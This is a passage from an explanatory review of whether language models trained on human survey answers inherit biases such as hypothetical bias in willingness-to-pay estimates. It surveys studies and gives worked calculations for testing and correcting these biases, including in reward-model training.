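A positive result would also need careful interpretation, because the original language model's training data probably included descriptions of the famous experiments. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a general-purpose model showed almost no framing effect until the prompt named the effect. Its answers then shifted by more than people's usually do. To see how much of an effect came from training on human answers, researchers would need to leave its name out of the prompts and run the same test on the model before and after that training.

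## Models of willingness to pay and hypothetical bias

Market researchers have started to use language models to estimate what customers would pay for a product, and some first train the models on earlier customer surveys. Respondents to most of these surveys do not have to buy anything. If they overstate what they would pay, a model trained on their answers may also produce estimates that are too high, and checking the model against another survey of the same kind would not reveal the error.

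### How large the bias is in people

*Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reports that in meta-analyses, mostly of surveys that ask directly for a value, stated values average between 1.2 and 3.13 times what people really pay. If people would really pay $20 for a bottle of wine, their stated values would average between $24 and about $63.

Their own review covers choice experiments, in which people pick between described options instead of naming a price. They found 57 studies that compared hypothetical choices with real or more realistic ones. Health studies often found negligible bias, studies of consumer goods and transport generally found significant bias, and environmental studies gave mixed results. The direction of the bias also varied, so an analyst can't correct every survey by dividing its prices by the same number. The meta-analyses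 also give conflicting results on whether choosing between options produces less bias than naming a price.

The bias tends to be larger when an answer makes people look good. In a 2012 experiment by Olof Johansson-Stenman and Henrik Svedsäter, people significantly overstated what they would give to a wildlife campaign but not what they would pay for a voucher. The researchers suggest that people enjoy seeing themselves as generous, and a hypothetical survey lets them do so without spending anything. They add that real donations may be inflated for a similar reason, so even real payments are an imperfect standard for goods of this kind.

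The bias can also differ in size between groups. In one study of a public good, it was three times as large among men as among women. A model that receives people's sex as input could learn such a difference and present it as a difference in what men and women want.

Many studies found hypothetical bias in how much people said they would pay in total, or in how many said they would buy, but not in how they traded one feature against another. Someone may overstate their willingness to buy a laptop but accurately report how much more they would pay for extra storage. A survey can therefore be useful for choosing a product's features even if it predicts sales poorly.

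### How surveys try to reduce it

In the second part of their review, Haghani and colleagues examine 56 studies of remedies. The main ones work as follows:

- **Warnings.** The survey explains hypothetical bias and asks people to avoid it. Researchers call this cheap talk.
- **Oaths.** People promise to answer truthfully.
- **Reminders.** The survey reminds people of their budget, or that they can choose to buy nothing.
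- **Consequences.** People learn that their answers may influence a real decision, such as whether a policy goes ahead.
- **Certainty questions.** People say how sure they are of each answer, and the analyst discounts the unsure ones, for example by counting an unsure "yes" as a "no".

Haghani and colleagues conclude that such remedies are effective overall, with some variation. But only some of the studies compared the corrected answers with real or realistic choices. Others compared two hypothetical surveys, one with the remedy and one without. That comparison can show that an oath lowers the amounts people say they would pay, but not that the lower amounts are accurate. For example, if people would really pay $20 but say $30, an oath that lowers the average answer to $14 has a large effect and still leaves an error of $6.

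Certainty questions have a similar weakness. Suppose 60% of people say they would buy a product, 45% say so and are at least fairly sure, and 25% are completely sure. The analyst has to choose one of these figures as the forecast, and only real sales can show which is closest.

Real payment addresses hypothetical bias most directly. Experimenters usually carry out one choice drawn at random and tell participants this in advance, so every choice might count. They must be able to deliver the product, which rules out many of the new products that companies most want to ask about.

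Haghani and colleagues found that only 2.7% of the choice-experiment studies they counted mention hypothetical bias or validity outside the survey in their title, abstract or keywords. Some of the others may have used a remedy without mentioning it there, but a developer who gathers old surveys to train a model will probably find that most of them did little to reduce the bias.

### How choices between products yield a price

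*Using LLMs for Market Research* (Brand, Israeli and Ngwe, 2025) used a kind of choice experiment that marketers call conjoint analysis. People see two versions of a product that differ in brand, price and other features, pick one, and say whether they would buy it. The researchers infer what a feature is worth to people from how they trade it against money, without asking them to name a price.

To do this, they fit a statistical model in which each feature adds to or subtracts from a product's appeal. If a feature adds b and each extra dollar subtracts a, then

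willingness to pay for the feature = b ÷ a

In a pilot study in March 2023, researchers gave text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model, choices between products that differed in features and price. Fluoride added 1.647 to a toothpaste's appeal and each dollar subtracted 0.484, so the implied value of fluoride was 1.647 ÷ 0.484 = $3.40. An earlier survey of people by Jessica Fong and colleagues had found $3.27. The results for deodorant were further apart. The model's choices implied that customers would pay $0.91 to avoid aluminium, while people's choices implied $1.97.

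The formula also shows how hypothetical bias could affect such a price. Suppose people's survey answers gave the same two numbers as the model's, but each dollar would subtract 0.726 if the money were real. Fluoride would then be worth $2.27, and the survey would overstate its value by half. If people merely chose less carefully in the survey, a and b would shrink in the same proportion and the estimated price would still be correct. If people were too ready to say they would buy toothpaste, the survey would exaggerate sales but not the value of fluoride.

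### What training on earlier surveys improved

For their main studies, Brand and colleagues surveyed about 300 people on each of five sets of products and put matching questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then fine-tuned the model on people's choices between ordinary toothpastes or laptops, and tested it on products with features missing from the training data. The table compares some of the implied prices. Prices for flavours are relative to mint.

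| Feature | People | Model before fine-tuning | Model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoride | $2.60 to $2.90 | $8.20 to $9.30 | Similar to people |
| Cucumber flavour (new) | Negative | Positive | Negative, within 30% of people |
| Pancake flavour (new) | About −$7.00 | Positive | −$2.40 |
| Built-in laptop projector (new) | About a third of the model's first value | About $1,074 | Close to people |

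A company relying on the original model might have launched a pancake toothpaste. The fine-tuned model's results would have weighed against the launch, though they still underestimated how much people disliked the idea. The newer GPT-4o's estimate for the projector was about $333 without fine-tuning, close to people's answers, so part of the improvement may come from using a better model.

Fine-tuning the model on laptop choices did not help with tablets. The model's values for tablet brand, storage and memory moved further from people's, and it wrongly implied that customers preferred smaller tablets. Fine-tuning also failed to fix the model's mistaken preference for smaller laptop screens.

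The model also reproduced differences between groups of customers poorly. Before fine-tuning, simulated customers earning under $50,000 declined to buy a laptop 95% of the time, compared with 34% for those earning over $150,000. The rates among people were 49% and 47%. Fine-tuning with information about income and sex brought the averages closer to people's but did not recover the differences between groups. Men in the survey valued a MacBook $50 less than a Microsoft laptop, while women valued it $249 more. The fine-tuned model estimated that men valued it $45 more and women $57 more.

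In the April 2026 version of their abstract, Brand and colleagues report that models without fine-tuning often produce inaccurate values, sometimes with the wrong sign. They recommend using models to supplement human studies rather than replace them. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites an earlier version of their work as an example of the bolder argument that language models are a viable substitute for studying consumers because they produce realistic prices and demand curves.

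### Why agreement with a survey is not enough

Suppose people say they would pay $30 for a bottle of wine but actually pay $20. A model that predicts $31 would score better against the survey than one that predicts $21, although the second is much closer to real sales. As with anchored film ratings, a developer with only the survey would choose the wrong model, and training the second model on the survey would make it less accurate about real sales. Collecting more survey answers would not help, because uniform inflation cannot be detected from the answers alone.

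The fine-tuning in Brand and colleagues' study could have taught the model hypothetical bias. The training examples describe a customer who is out shopping and ask whether the customer bought one of the laptops, but the recorded answers come from people who had only said whether they were interested in buying. A model trained on these examples learns to answer questions about purchases the way people answer questions about their intentions. Fine-tuning also moved the share of simulated customers who bought nothing closer to the share in the survey. This is an improvement if the survey is right, but hypothetical bias often distorts survey estimates of how many people would buy.

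Brand and colleagues acknowledge that such surveys have well-known shortcomings but call them the best available benchmark. Their comparison for fluoride has firmer support, because Fong and colleagues had checked their toothpaste and deodorant survey against market outcomes and found that it matched them. The model's agreement with that survey on fluoride is therefore indirect evidence that the model's value was realistic. The newer surveys of people gave similar values for fluoride, but the values for laptops and tablets have no comparable check against market outcomes.

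*Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026), a Stanford working paper, uses language models to predict how much people would need to be paid to give up digital and traditional goods. Giving the models detailed information about each person beyond demographics significantly improved their predictions, and fine-tuning improved them further. Accuracy varied across goods and groups of people.

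The people whose answers this study used probably had nothing real at stake. *LLM Agents Predicting the Valuation of Goods* (Enriquez, Kazinnik and Nguyen, 2024) appears to be a registration of the same project. The researchers planned to use an existing British survey and a new online one, but did not state in the public registration whether anyone in the new survey would actually give anything up.

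*Free Digital Products and Aggregate Economic Measurement* (Coyle and Nguyen, 2023) reports a British survey that asked people how much they would need to be paid to go without each of 30 products, such as Facebook, online search or public parks, for a month or a year. The two largest waves had 10,000 respondents each. Nobody actually had to give up a product, and Coyle and Nguyen note that withdrawing many of them, such as email, would have been impractical or unethical. They see no strong reason for people to misstate their values strategically. However, people can also exaggerate unintentionally, because they have never tried to live without a product.

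Respondents also had to pick from fixed price bands. This limits the influence of extreme answers, but all respondents saw the same bands, which may have shifted their answers as the answer scale does in the television question. Answers also depend on whether people are asked what they would accept to give something up or what they would pay to keep it. Coyle and Nguyen cite a study by Cass Sunstein in which the median person wanted $59 to give up Facebook but would pay only $1 to keep it. A model that predicts the $59 figure well has learned how people answer that question, but it hasn't learned what Facebook is worth to them.

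*Pay What LLM Wants* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses people's answers about hypothetical spending, although it argues that decisions involving money are a better test than attitude surveys because people face realistic constraints. The study gave 522 Koreans a questionnaire about pay-what-you-want, a pricing scheme in which customers decide how much to pay. Nobody appears to have bought a ticket. Respondents said whether they would attend an art exhibition and a concert at the regular price, whether they would attend if they could set the price, and how much they would then pay.

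Three language models received each person's answers to 65 background questions and tried to predict their responses to hypothetical questions about pay-what-you-want tickets. Each model predicted all of a person's responses correctly for fewer than 5% of participants. The models were better at identifying which characteristics went with higher or lower payments across the group, but their predicted prices clustered around a few amounts, while people's stated prices varied widely. Even perfect predictions would not show what people actually pay, because the stated prices were hypothetical. Real pay-what-you-want payments would not show the most people are willing to pay either, because customers can pay less than a ticket is worth to them.

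### Correcting a model with survey answers

In *Large Language Models for Market Research*, Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024) present a method that does not assume a language model's answers are right. They tested it on a survey of preferences between COVID-19 vaccines. Simply adding simulated answers to 50 human ones did not improve the estimates, and with most models the estimates got worse as the number of simulated answers grew.

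Their correction has three steps. First, people and the language model answer some of the same questions, and the researchers estimate how likely a person is to make each choice, given the options and the model's choice. Next, the model answers many more questions, and the researchers replace each of its answers with the estimated probabilities. Finally, they fit the usual statistical model of preferences to these probabilities.

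Suppose a language model accepts a vaccine in 80% of cases. People accept it in 60% of the cases where the model accepts and in 30% of those where it refuses. The corrected acceptance rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%. The model can be badly wrong and still be useful if its answers help predict people's answers.

Wang and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, their estimates converge on the values that a very large survey would give. They found that the method reduced the human data needed for a given accuracy by 24.9% to 79.8%, and a second study, on sports cars, supported the result. But the method doesn't correct bias in the survey answers themselves. If 54% of people say they would accept the vaccine and 45% really would, the correction removes the language model's error of 26 percentage points but leaves the survey's error of nine points.

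This limitation may matter little for vaccines, since health surveys often show negligible hypothetical bias, but it could matter more for sports cars. The method would work equally well with real purchases instead of survey answers, so the weakness is in the human data.

### Comparing models with real behaviour

Some researchers have used choices with real stakes to measure the value of free products. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why traditional economic measures miss billions in value* describes an experiment in which 2,885 Americans chose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in exchange for a payment of between $1 and $1,000. The researchers told participants that they would carry out one in 200 choices and monitor whether those people stayed off Facebook. Participants required a median payment of $42.17 to give it up for the month.

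*LLM Time Machines* compares language models with experiments of this kind, run on representative American samples between 2016 and 2024. The models' valuations were similar to people's and changed similarly over time. This is better evidence than agreement with a hypothetical survey, because a model that had learned a large hypothetical bias should have given valuations that differed from people's. However, the Facebook results were public and may have been in the models' pretraining data. A stricter test would use products that researchers first valued after a model's training ended.

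Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Economic Modeling*, used a field experiment in which an online shop added new features to its fast delivery options in some parts of the United States but not others. Among customers placing real orders, the share choosing same-day delivery fell by 0.60 percentage points. The researchers then had a language model play thousands of customers choosing between similar options. The share choosing same-day delivery also fell in the simulation, but by 3.50 points, almost six times as much.

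To correct this, they used real results from 10% of the regions. They weighted the simulated customers and orders so that the choices matched the real delivery shares in those regions, then applied the same weighting rule elsewhere. The table shows the estimated change in the share of same-day delivery.

| Source of the estimate | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Real customers, 10% of regions | −0.57 ± 0.27 |
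| Real customers, the other regions | −0.60 ± 0.09 |
| Corrected model, the other regions | −0.65 ± 0.10 |
| A different correction, the other regions | −0.39 ± 0.09 |

The first correction came close to the real result, with a much narrower range than the small experiment gave alone. The other correction, based on the same data, was off by a third, and the ranges do not include the error from choosing the wrong kind of correction. Telling the language model the local delivery shares in its prompt removed almost all of the effect, leaving a change of +0.04 points. The method also predicted later results poorly from early ones. Using only the first day of real data, it estimated a fall of 0.24 points.

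The sixfold exaggeration could come from hypothetical bias, the model's own mistakes, or both. The prompt asked the model to imagine some delivery options and say which it would prefer, and people might also overreact to a new feature when asked this way. But no people answered the same hypothetical question, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. The distinction doesn't matter to a shop that only wants a good forecast, because a correction based on real orders can reduce both.

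Zhang and colleagues also applied their approach to a conjoint survey about delivery. Correcting the model with 10% of the answers for one product brought its estimates closer to those from the full survey. Because the survey measured what people said they would choose, any hypothetical bias in their answers would remain after the correction.

### When simulated demand goes wrong for another reason

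A model's estimates of demand can be wrong even if its training data contain no hypothetical bias. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, George Gui and Olivier Toubia found that language models make unintended assumptions about details that a prompt leaves out. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether a customer would buy "a bottle of wine" for $10, and then for $80. The model may respond as if the $80 bottle were a better wine, though the researcher meant to change only the price. Demand then seems to fall less than it would if a shop raised the price of the same bottle.

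This could explain a pattern that Brand and colleagues found. When they told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the customer earned over $150,000, raising a laptop's price made the model more likely to choose it. Perhaps the model treated a high price as a sign of quality, or associated high income with a taste for expensive things.

Hypothetical bias and unintended assumptions can both make customers seem too insensitive to price, but they need different remedies. Describing the wine in detail should reduce unintended assumptions but not hypothetical bias. A survey warning about hypothetical bias would not stop a model from assuming that a higher price means a better wine.

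### Advice rated before its consequences are known

Ratings of chatbot answers have a similar weakness. A rater who reads advice about which laptop to buy usually judges it without buying the laptop or finding out whether it suits them. Confident but wrong advice can therefore earn a high rating, and a reward model trained on such ratings would also score it highly.

In 2025 Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed RLHS, a method that shows raters a simulated outcome of following a chatbot's advice before they rate it. A rater might learn that the recommended laptop lacks a feature the customer asked for. Chatbots trained on this hindsight feedback helped people achieve their goals better than chatbots trained on immediate feedback did.

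The comparison shows that the timing of feedback can affect a trained model, but not whether stakes do. Seeing a simulated outcome gives raters more information, but they still lose nothing if the advice is bad. This is like a survey that lets people taste a wine before they name a price, without making them pay for it.

### Training one model on each kind of answer

None of the pricing studies above compares a model trained on hypothetical answers with one trained on answers given to the same questions with real stakes. Such an experiment would show directly whether a model inherits hypothetical bias. Researchers would randomly assign people to answer with or without real stakes, train a copy of the same model on each set of answers, and ask both copies about new products without mentioning stakes in the prompt.

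Suppose people say they would pay an average of $45 for a new set of wines but actually pay $30. If a model trained on hypothetical answers predicts $44 and one trained on real payments predicts $31, the models have reproduced $13 of the $15 gap. If both predict $38, the choice of training data made no difference, and any error must come from another source, such as pretraining. Training two more models on separate samples of hypothetical answers would show how much predictions differ by chance. Researchers should also compare the models' values for individual features and their forecasts of how many people would buy, since hypothetical bias often affects these differently.

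The experiment need not be very expensive. If the researchers carried out one choice in 200, as in the Facebook study, they would carry out only about 14 for a sample of 2,885 people. They could also train another copy of the model on both sets of answers, with the stakes stated in each prompt. If it learned the difference, a company could use it to predict paid choices even where the company had only hypothetical answers. The company would still have to check these predictions against sales, since the bias varies between products.

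## How to test for an inherited bias and correct it

Researchers could test whether a model inherits any given response bias by training a separate model on each kind of answer, as long as they control the conditions under which the questions are asked. To test whether a model reproduces a bias, they keep the model the same and change its input.

### Training a model on each set of labels

1. Choose two conditions of asking that differ in one respect, such as a labelling screen with both questions together and one that splits them.
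2. Assign raters to the conditions at random and give both groups the same items.
3. Set some items aside. Train a copy of the same model on each group's labels for the other items, and repeat the training with several random seeds, because chance also affects what a model learns.
4. Have every copy predict labels for the items set aside, and average the predictions over the seeds.
5. Divide the difference between the two models' predictions by the difference between the two groups' labels for those items.

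In the hate speech experiment, people labelled 51.6% of tweets offensive when both questions shared a screen, and 59.0% when they judged all the tweets for offensive language first. If classifiers trained on the two designs gave new tweets average probabilities of being offensive of 52% and 58%, the classifiers would have inherited 6 of the 7.4 points, or 81% of the shift.

Comparing predicted probabilities is better than comparing yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose every tweet has a 59% chance of an "offensive" label in one design and a 52% chance in the other. With a 50% cutoff, classifiers trained on either design would flag every tweet, which would hide the seven-point difference. If the chances were 51% and 49%, one classifier would flag every tweet and the other none, even though the difference is only two points.

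A share close to 100% is unsurprising for a classifier, because the usual training method pushes its average probability towards the average of its labels. A shift in the labels' average therefore passes into the predictions almost automatically. Calculating the share separately for different types of item, such as hateful tweets and merely rude ones, is more informative because it shows whether the model has learned which items the condition affects most. For a reward model trained on choices, an equal shift in every answer's score cancels out, so researchers would instead compare how much each model favours a feature such as a list.

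The test also needs to measure how much models differ by chance. Kern and colleagues trained each classifier ten times, which averages out the randomness of training. But all ten runs used the same labels, so the results still depend on which raters happened to be in each group. To measure this variation, researchers can split each group of raters in half at random and train a separate model on each half. A gap of 6 points between conditions is much weaker evidence of a real effect if two models trained under the same condition differ by 3 points than if they differ by 0.5.

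Since raters are assigned to the groups at random, a gap much larger than chance would produce must come from the conditions. But the test does not show which condition is closer to what raters really think, and it misses any bias that both conditions share. The result may also differ for other models.

### How many labels this takes

Researchers first need enough labels to detect a difference between the two groups of raters. If the true shares are p₁ and p₂, the standard formula is

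labels per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For 51.6% and 59.0%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.492 ÷ 0.0055, or about 700 labels per group.

This assumes that all the labels are independent. But some people call nearly everything offensive and others almost nothing, so 50 labels from one person contain less information than one label each from 50 people. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, which multiplies the sample size by

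1 + ρ × (m − 1)

where m is the number of labels per rater and ρ is the correlation between labels from the same rater. With 50 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 5.9, so each group needs about 4,150 labels.

| Labels per rater | Labels per group | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 700 |
| 10 | 1,340 | 134 |
| 50 | 4,150 | 83 |
| 200 | 14,700 | 74 |

Asking each person for more labels soon stops helping. With this correlation, the study needs at least 70 people per group, however many tweets each person labels. Most correlations of this kind are between 0 and 0.2. If the correlation were 0.2 and each person labeled 50 tweets, the study would need about 7,600 labels per group. A small pilot could provide a rough estimate of the correlation.

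Kern and colleagues had about 9,000 labels per design. If the correlation was 0.1, they were equivalent to about 1,500 independent labels, enough to reliably detect gaps of about 5 points but not the reported 1.4-point gap for hate speech. This calculation is somewhat pessimistic because both groups labelled the same tweets, so differences between tweets largely cancel.

A difference between trained models can be harder to detect than a difference between labels. Detecting a shift half as large takes about four times as many labels, so a study may need up to four times as many if the models inherit only half of the bias. Testing which of two models is closer to human judgments also takes many ratings. In simulations for *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), a test set of 1,000 items needed at least 25 ratings per item when the researchers scored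 models by their average error. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that studies need still more ratings once the analysis accounts for how each rater behaves across items. An analysis that treats every label as independent can therefore make a chance difference look significant.

### Changing the condition in a model's input

To test whether a model reproduces a bias, researchers write pairs of inputs that differ only in the detail expected to cause it, such as a question about a bottle of wine that first mentions either $10 or $80. They give the model each version many times and average its answers. They also put the same questions to randomly assigned groups of people, because the effect may be larger or smaller for these items than in older studies. If people name prices that average $6 higher after seeing $80 instead of $10, and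 the model's average rises by $3, the model reproduces half of the effect.

Researchers should compare the model's shifts with people's item by item, because averages can hide errors. Suppose seeing a higher number raises people's prices by $12 for wine and by nothing for batteries, while the model's prices rise by $6 for both. The average shifts match, but the model is wrong about both products. Researchers should also try a change that would not affect people, such as a few misspellings, in case the model reacts to any change at all.

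This test is quick but does not show where the model learned the effect. To find out, researchers could run the test on a language model before and after training it on people's answers. They could also train another copy on the same answers with the anchors shuffled, so that the anchors no longer predict the prices. If only the copy trained with the correct anchors became more sensitive to new anchors, it must have learned this from people's answers.

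Researchers can't run this test on a film recommender that receives only a user and a film, because its input contains no condition to change.

### Corrections while collecting ratings

The rating task is the best place to start, because most later corrections depend on information that developers have to record while collecting ratings. Sometimes developers can remove the cause of a bias, for instance by hiding predicted ratings from raters or by making some hypothetical payments real.

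Developers can randomise the conditions they cannot remove and record what each rater saw. Eckman and colleagues recommend showing each annotator the items in a different random order, testing the task on a few people first, and recording how long each item takes and which answers people revise. A developer could vary the wording for only a tenth of the raters and still estimate its effect. In the offensive-language example, that tenth would have to include about 83 people per version.

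A random order does not remove fatigue, for which Chew and colleagues suggest shorter sessions and breaks. They also recommend having several annotators judge the same items more than once, which they expect to cost only modestly more.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating items in a later session to find non-attitudes, and rewording them to find preferences that people construct on the spot. They would exclude answers that fail every check or give them less weight. Partly consistent answers could still be useful with suitable weights.

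Consistent answers can still be biased. A rater who always adds half a star after seeing a high number will give an item the same rating each time it follows that number. Two raters can each be consistent while answering different questions, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other emotionally supportive. Having raters repeat an item with a different number would reveal the number's effect. It would also need fewer people than comparing two groups, because it compares each rater with themselves. The two ratings should be far enough apart in time that people don't just remember their first answer.

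A "no opinion" option lets labellers without a view say so, but they may rarely use it, as happened in the earlier experiment with a "don't know" option. Developers therefore can't assume that everyone who gives a rating has an opinion.

Eckman and colleagues also discuss reweighting raters to match a population, but this does not remove a shift that affects every group equally.

### Corrections in the model and after training

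If developers recorded the conditions under which people gave their ratings, they can give the model those conditions as an input and hold them fixed when it makes predictions. For example, one classifier could train on labels from all five versions of the hate speech screen, with the version as an input, and then predict every label as if people had used the same screen.

If the model takes the survey conditions as an input, the right setting for that input depends on the bias. For anchoring, the developer can set it to "no number shown", and the training data should include some ratings collected that way. For an order effect, the developer can average the model's predictions across positions. For a question that can be worded with "forbid" or "allow", neither wording is neutral, so the developer has to choose one and report which.

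This correction works only if the model has learned how the condition affects ratings. If a language model receives the condition as a few words in a long prompt, it may learn to ignore them, and changing them will then have no effect. The input test shows whether this has happened. The correction also fails if people rate each item under only one condition, for example if they rate comedies only on Fridays.

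A developer with no record of the conditions can still calibrate the finished model to a small sample of ratings gathered without the bias. In the earlier film example, everyone saw an anchor of 8, and the model predicted 6.6 and 5.9 for films with true scores of 6 and 5. The straight line that fits these two films is

corrected score = (prediction − 2.4) ÷ 0.7

It turns a prediction of 7.3 for a third film into 7, which is correct if the anchor had the same weight for that film. In practice, a developer would fit the line to many films.

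Such a line cannot fix the ranking if raters saw a low anchor for the better film and a high anchor for the worse one, because a rising line keeps the films in the model's order. A small sample can also be too imprecise. With 200 independent labels, the estimated share of offensive tweets has a standard error of about 3.5 points, nearly half the 7.4-point shift.

### Giving less weight to suspect choices

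Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose a correction that needs no record of the conditions. A language model acts as a judge and estimates which choices reflect a cognitive bias, and the reward model then learns less from those choices. The method adds a reliability term to the Bradley-Terry model:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−reliability × (r_A − r_B)))

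With a reliability of 1, this is the usual model. With a reliability of 0, the choice is a coin toss and the reward model learns nothing from it. Developers normally use one value for all choices, but Horter and colleagues calculate it for each choice:

reliability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))

Here D is the judge's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the choice reflects a bias. Reliability is one half when D equals the threshold θ, and k controls how sharply it falls as D rises. In the main experiment θ was 0.40 and k was 30, so a choice with a D of 0.3 has a reliability of 0.95 and one with a D of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.05. When two answers have equal scores, the less reliable choice changes them about a twentieth as much as the more reliable one.

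The estimate depends on which answer the rater chose, so a rater who avoids a common fallacy keeps nearly full weight. In a test on a smaller dataset, the tuned model gave the correct answer 54.6% of the time when the weights depended on the chosen answer, and 9.4% of the time when they depended on the question alone.

The main experiment used questions about 29 biases from Malberg and colleagues' collection, each with a biased answer and a correct one. For each training question, the researchers created three labels that favoured the biased answer and one that favoured the correct answer, without collecting preferences from people. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to tune Mistral 7B, a small language model, and tested the tuned model on 2,900 other questions. They also tried other ratios. The table shows how often the tuned model gave the correct answer, compared with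 42.4% before tuning.

| Biased labels for each correct label | Ordinary training | Weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |
| Varying at random between questions | 49.3% | 83.7% |

With three biased labels for each correct one, ordinary training taught the model to give the biased answer almost every time. Giving all choices the same lower reliability did not help, because the biased labels still outnumbered the correct ones. With the judge's weights, three choices with a reliability of 0.05 count for much less than one at 0.95.

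The 1.8% figure partly reflects how the researchers constructed the labels, with the same biased majority on every question. Real raters would probably do better on some questions than others. When the number of biased labels varied between questions, ordinary training gave 49.3% correct answers.

Weighting also helped a second language model, Qwen3 8B, which improved from 45.8% before tuning to 60.0%. Mistral's score on a general test of truthfulness hardly changed. On the smaller dataset, weighting produced 49.2% correct answers and ordinary training about 10%, but with only 21 test questions, the improvement over the untuned model was not significant.

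The method's success depended on how well the judge, another version of Mistral, could spot each bias. Overall, the judge identified the more biased of two answers 82% of the time. For the 21 biases where it was right more than 85% of the time, weighting raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, the increase was at most 1 point.

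Horter and colleagues also added random errors to the judge's estimates and found that the weights still did more good than harm on average, even when the judge was barely better than chance. But they did not train new models with the recalculated weights. The results for the four hardest biases suggest that a judge this poor would bring almost no benefit.

Every question had a known right answer, so a judge that could spot the biased answer could usually identify the correct one too. Training on the judge's verdicts alone might have worked just as well. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random weights but not with this alternative. They also needed some known answers to set up the method, including 20 examples of each bias to correct the judge's consistent errors.

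The judge is given the question and the answers but not the conditions under which someone rated them. It can detect a fallacy in an answer, but not whether a rater chose that answer because it came first. The method is therefore unsuitable for biases that come only from the design of the labelling screen.

It could also overrule real preferences. Someone who prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000 may simply dislike risk, but a judge looking for the certainty effect could cut that choice's influence to a twentieth of normal. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only in situations where psychological experiments have long shown people to be less rational. However, a bias that affects people on average in those experiments may not explain a particular rater's choice. A developer could show raters some of the choices that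 the judge marked down, explain the suspected bias, and ask whether they would now choose differently.

### When a wrong correction does harm

A correction can make ratings worse if it relies on a wrong account of how people err. Suppose a film's true score is 5, raters see an anchor of 8, and the weight of the anchor, w, is 0.3. Their average rating is then 5.9. The table shows the corrected score a developer would get from the anchoring formula with different guesses at w.

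| Assumed w | Estimated true score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 5.90 | +0.90 |
| 0.2 | 5.38 | +0.38 |
| 0.3 (correct) | 5.00 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 4.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 3.80 | −1.20 |
| −0.2 (ratings move away from the anchor) | 6.25 | +1.25 |

Correcting with any guess between 0 and about 0.46 gives a better estimate than not correcting. A larger guess makes the estimate worse, and so does assuming that the anchor pushes ratings away from it.

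Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known goals and known errors, such as shortsightedness or too much optimism. They then used an algorithm to infer the goals from the simulated behaviour. When the algorithm treated systematic errors as random mistakes, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guess. Assuming the right type of error often gave much better results than assuming random mistakes, even when the assumed strength of the error was wrong.

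Some errors even made people's goals easier to infer. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned further ahead merged similarly whether or not they cared about speed. Shortsighted drivers went off the road to overtake only if speed mattered enough to them, so their mistake showed that they cared about speed. According to the formula, anchoring does not help in this way, because the anchor contains no information about the rater's opinion and reduces the weight of that opinion in the rating. Correcting for a w of 0.3 also increases the random noise in each rating by about 43%.

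An algorithm can also learn people's errors instead of assuming them. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, simulated people moved around a grid in search of rewards, and an algorithm tried to infer what they valued. Acting on its conclusions earned 67% of the maximum reward when the algorithm assumed perfect behaviour, 80% when it assumed random mistakes, and 86% to 90% when it learned the errors from data.

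The flexible method was less precise when a simple assumption was true. For people who made no errors, an exact model of perfect behaviour earned 98% of the maximum, compared with about 87% for the methods that learned the errors. But that model earned only about 9% for people who made random mistakes. Learning the errors also required either some tasks with known goals or a starting assumption that people are fairly competent. Without either, the method earned less than 3%.

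The limit on such errors in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* takes this form:

average squared error in inferred preferences ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average gap between assumed and real behaviour

The gap is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and c is a positive constant that depends on how behaviour responds to preferences. Roughly, the result requires that once strengthening a preference makes an action less likely, strengthening it further does not make the action more likely again. The result is compatible with the harm that Chan and colleagues found, because treating shortsightedness as random error can create a large gap, and the formula then allows a large error in the inferred preferences.

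The same researchers also tested this with ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An algorithm that assumed near-perfect play was therefore wrong about where they were trying to land. Its error decreased as the researchers brought its assumptions closer to how the people actually played.

Most of these results come from simulated people whose goals the researchers set. With real ratings, a developer does not know the size of the bias in advance. A safer approach is to test each correction on some ratings gathered without the bias and use it only if it brings the model's predictions closer to those ratings.
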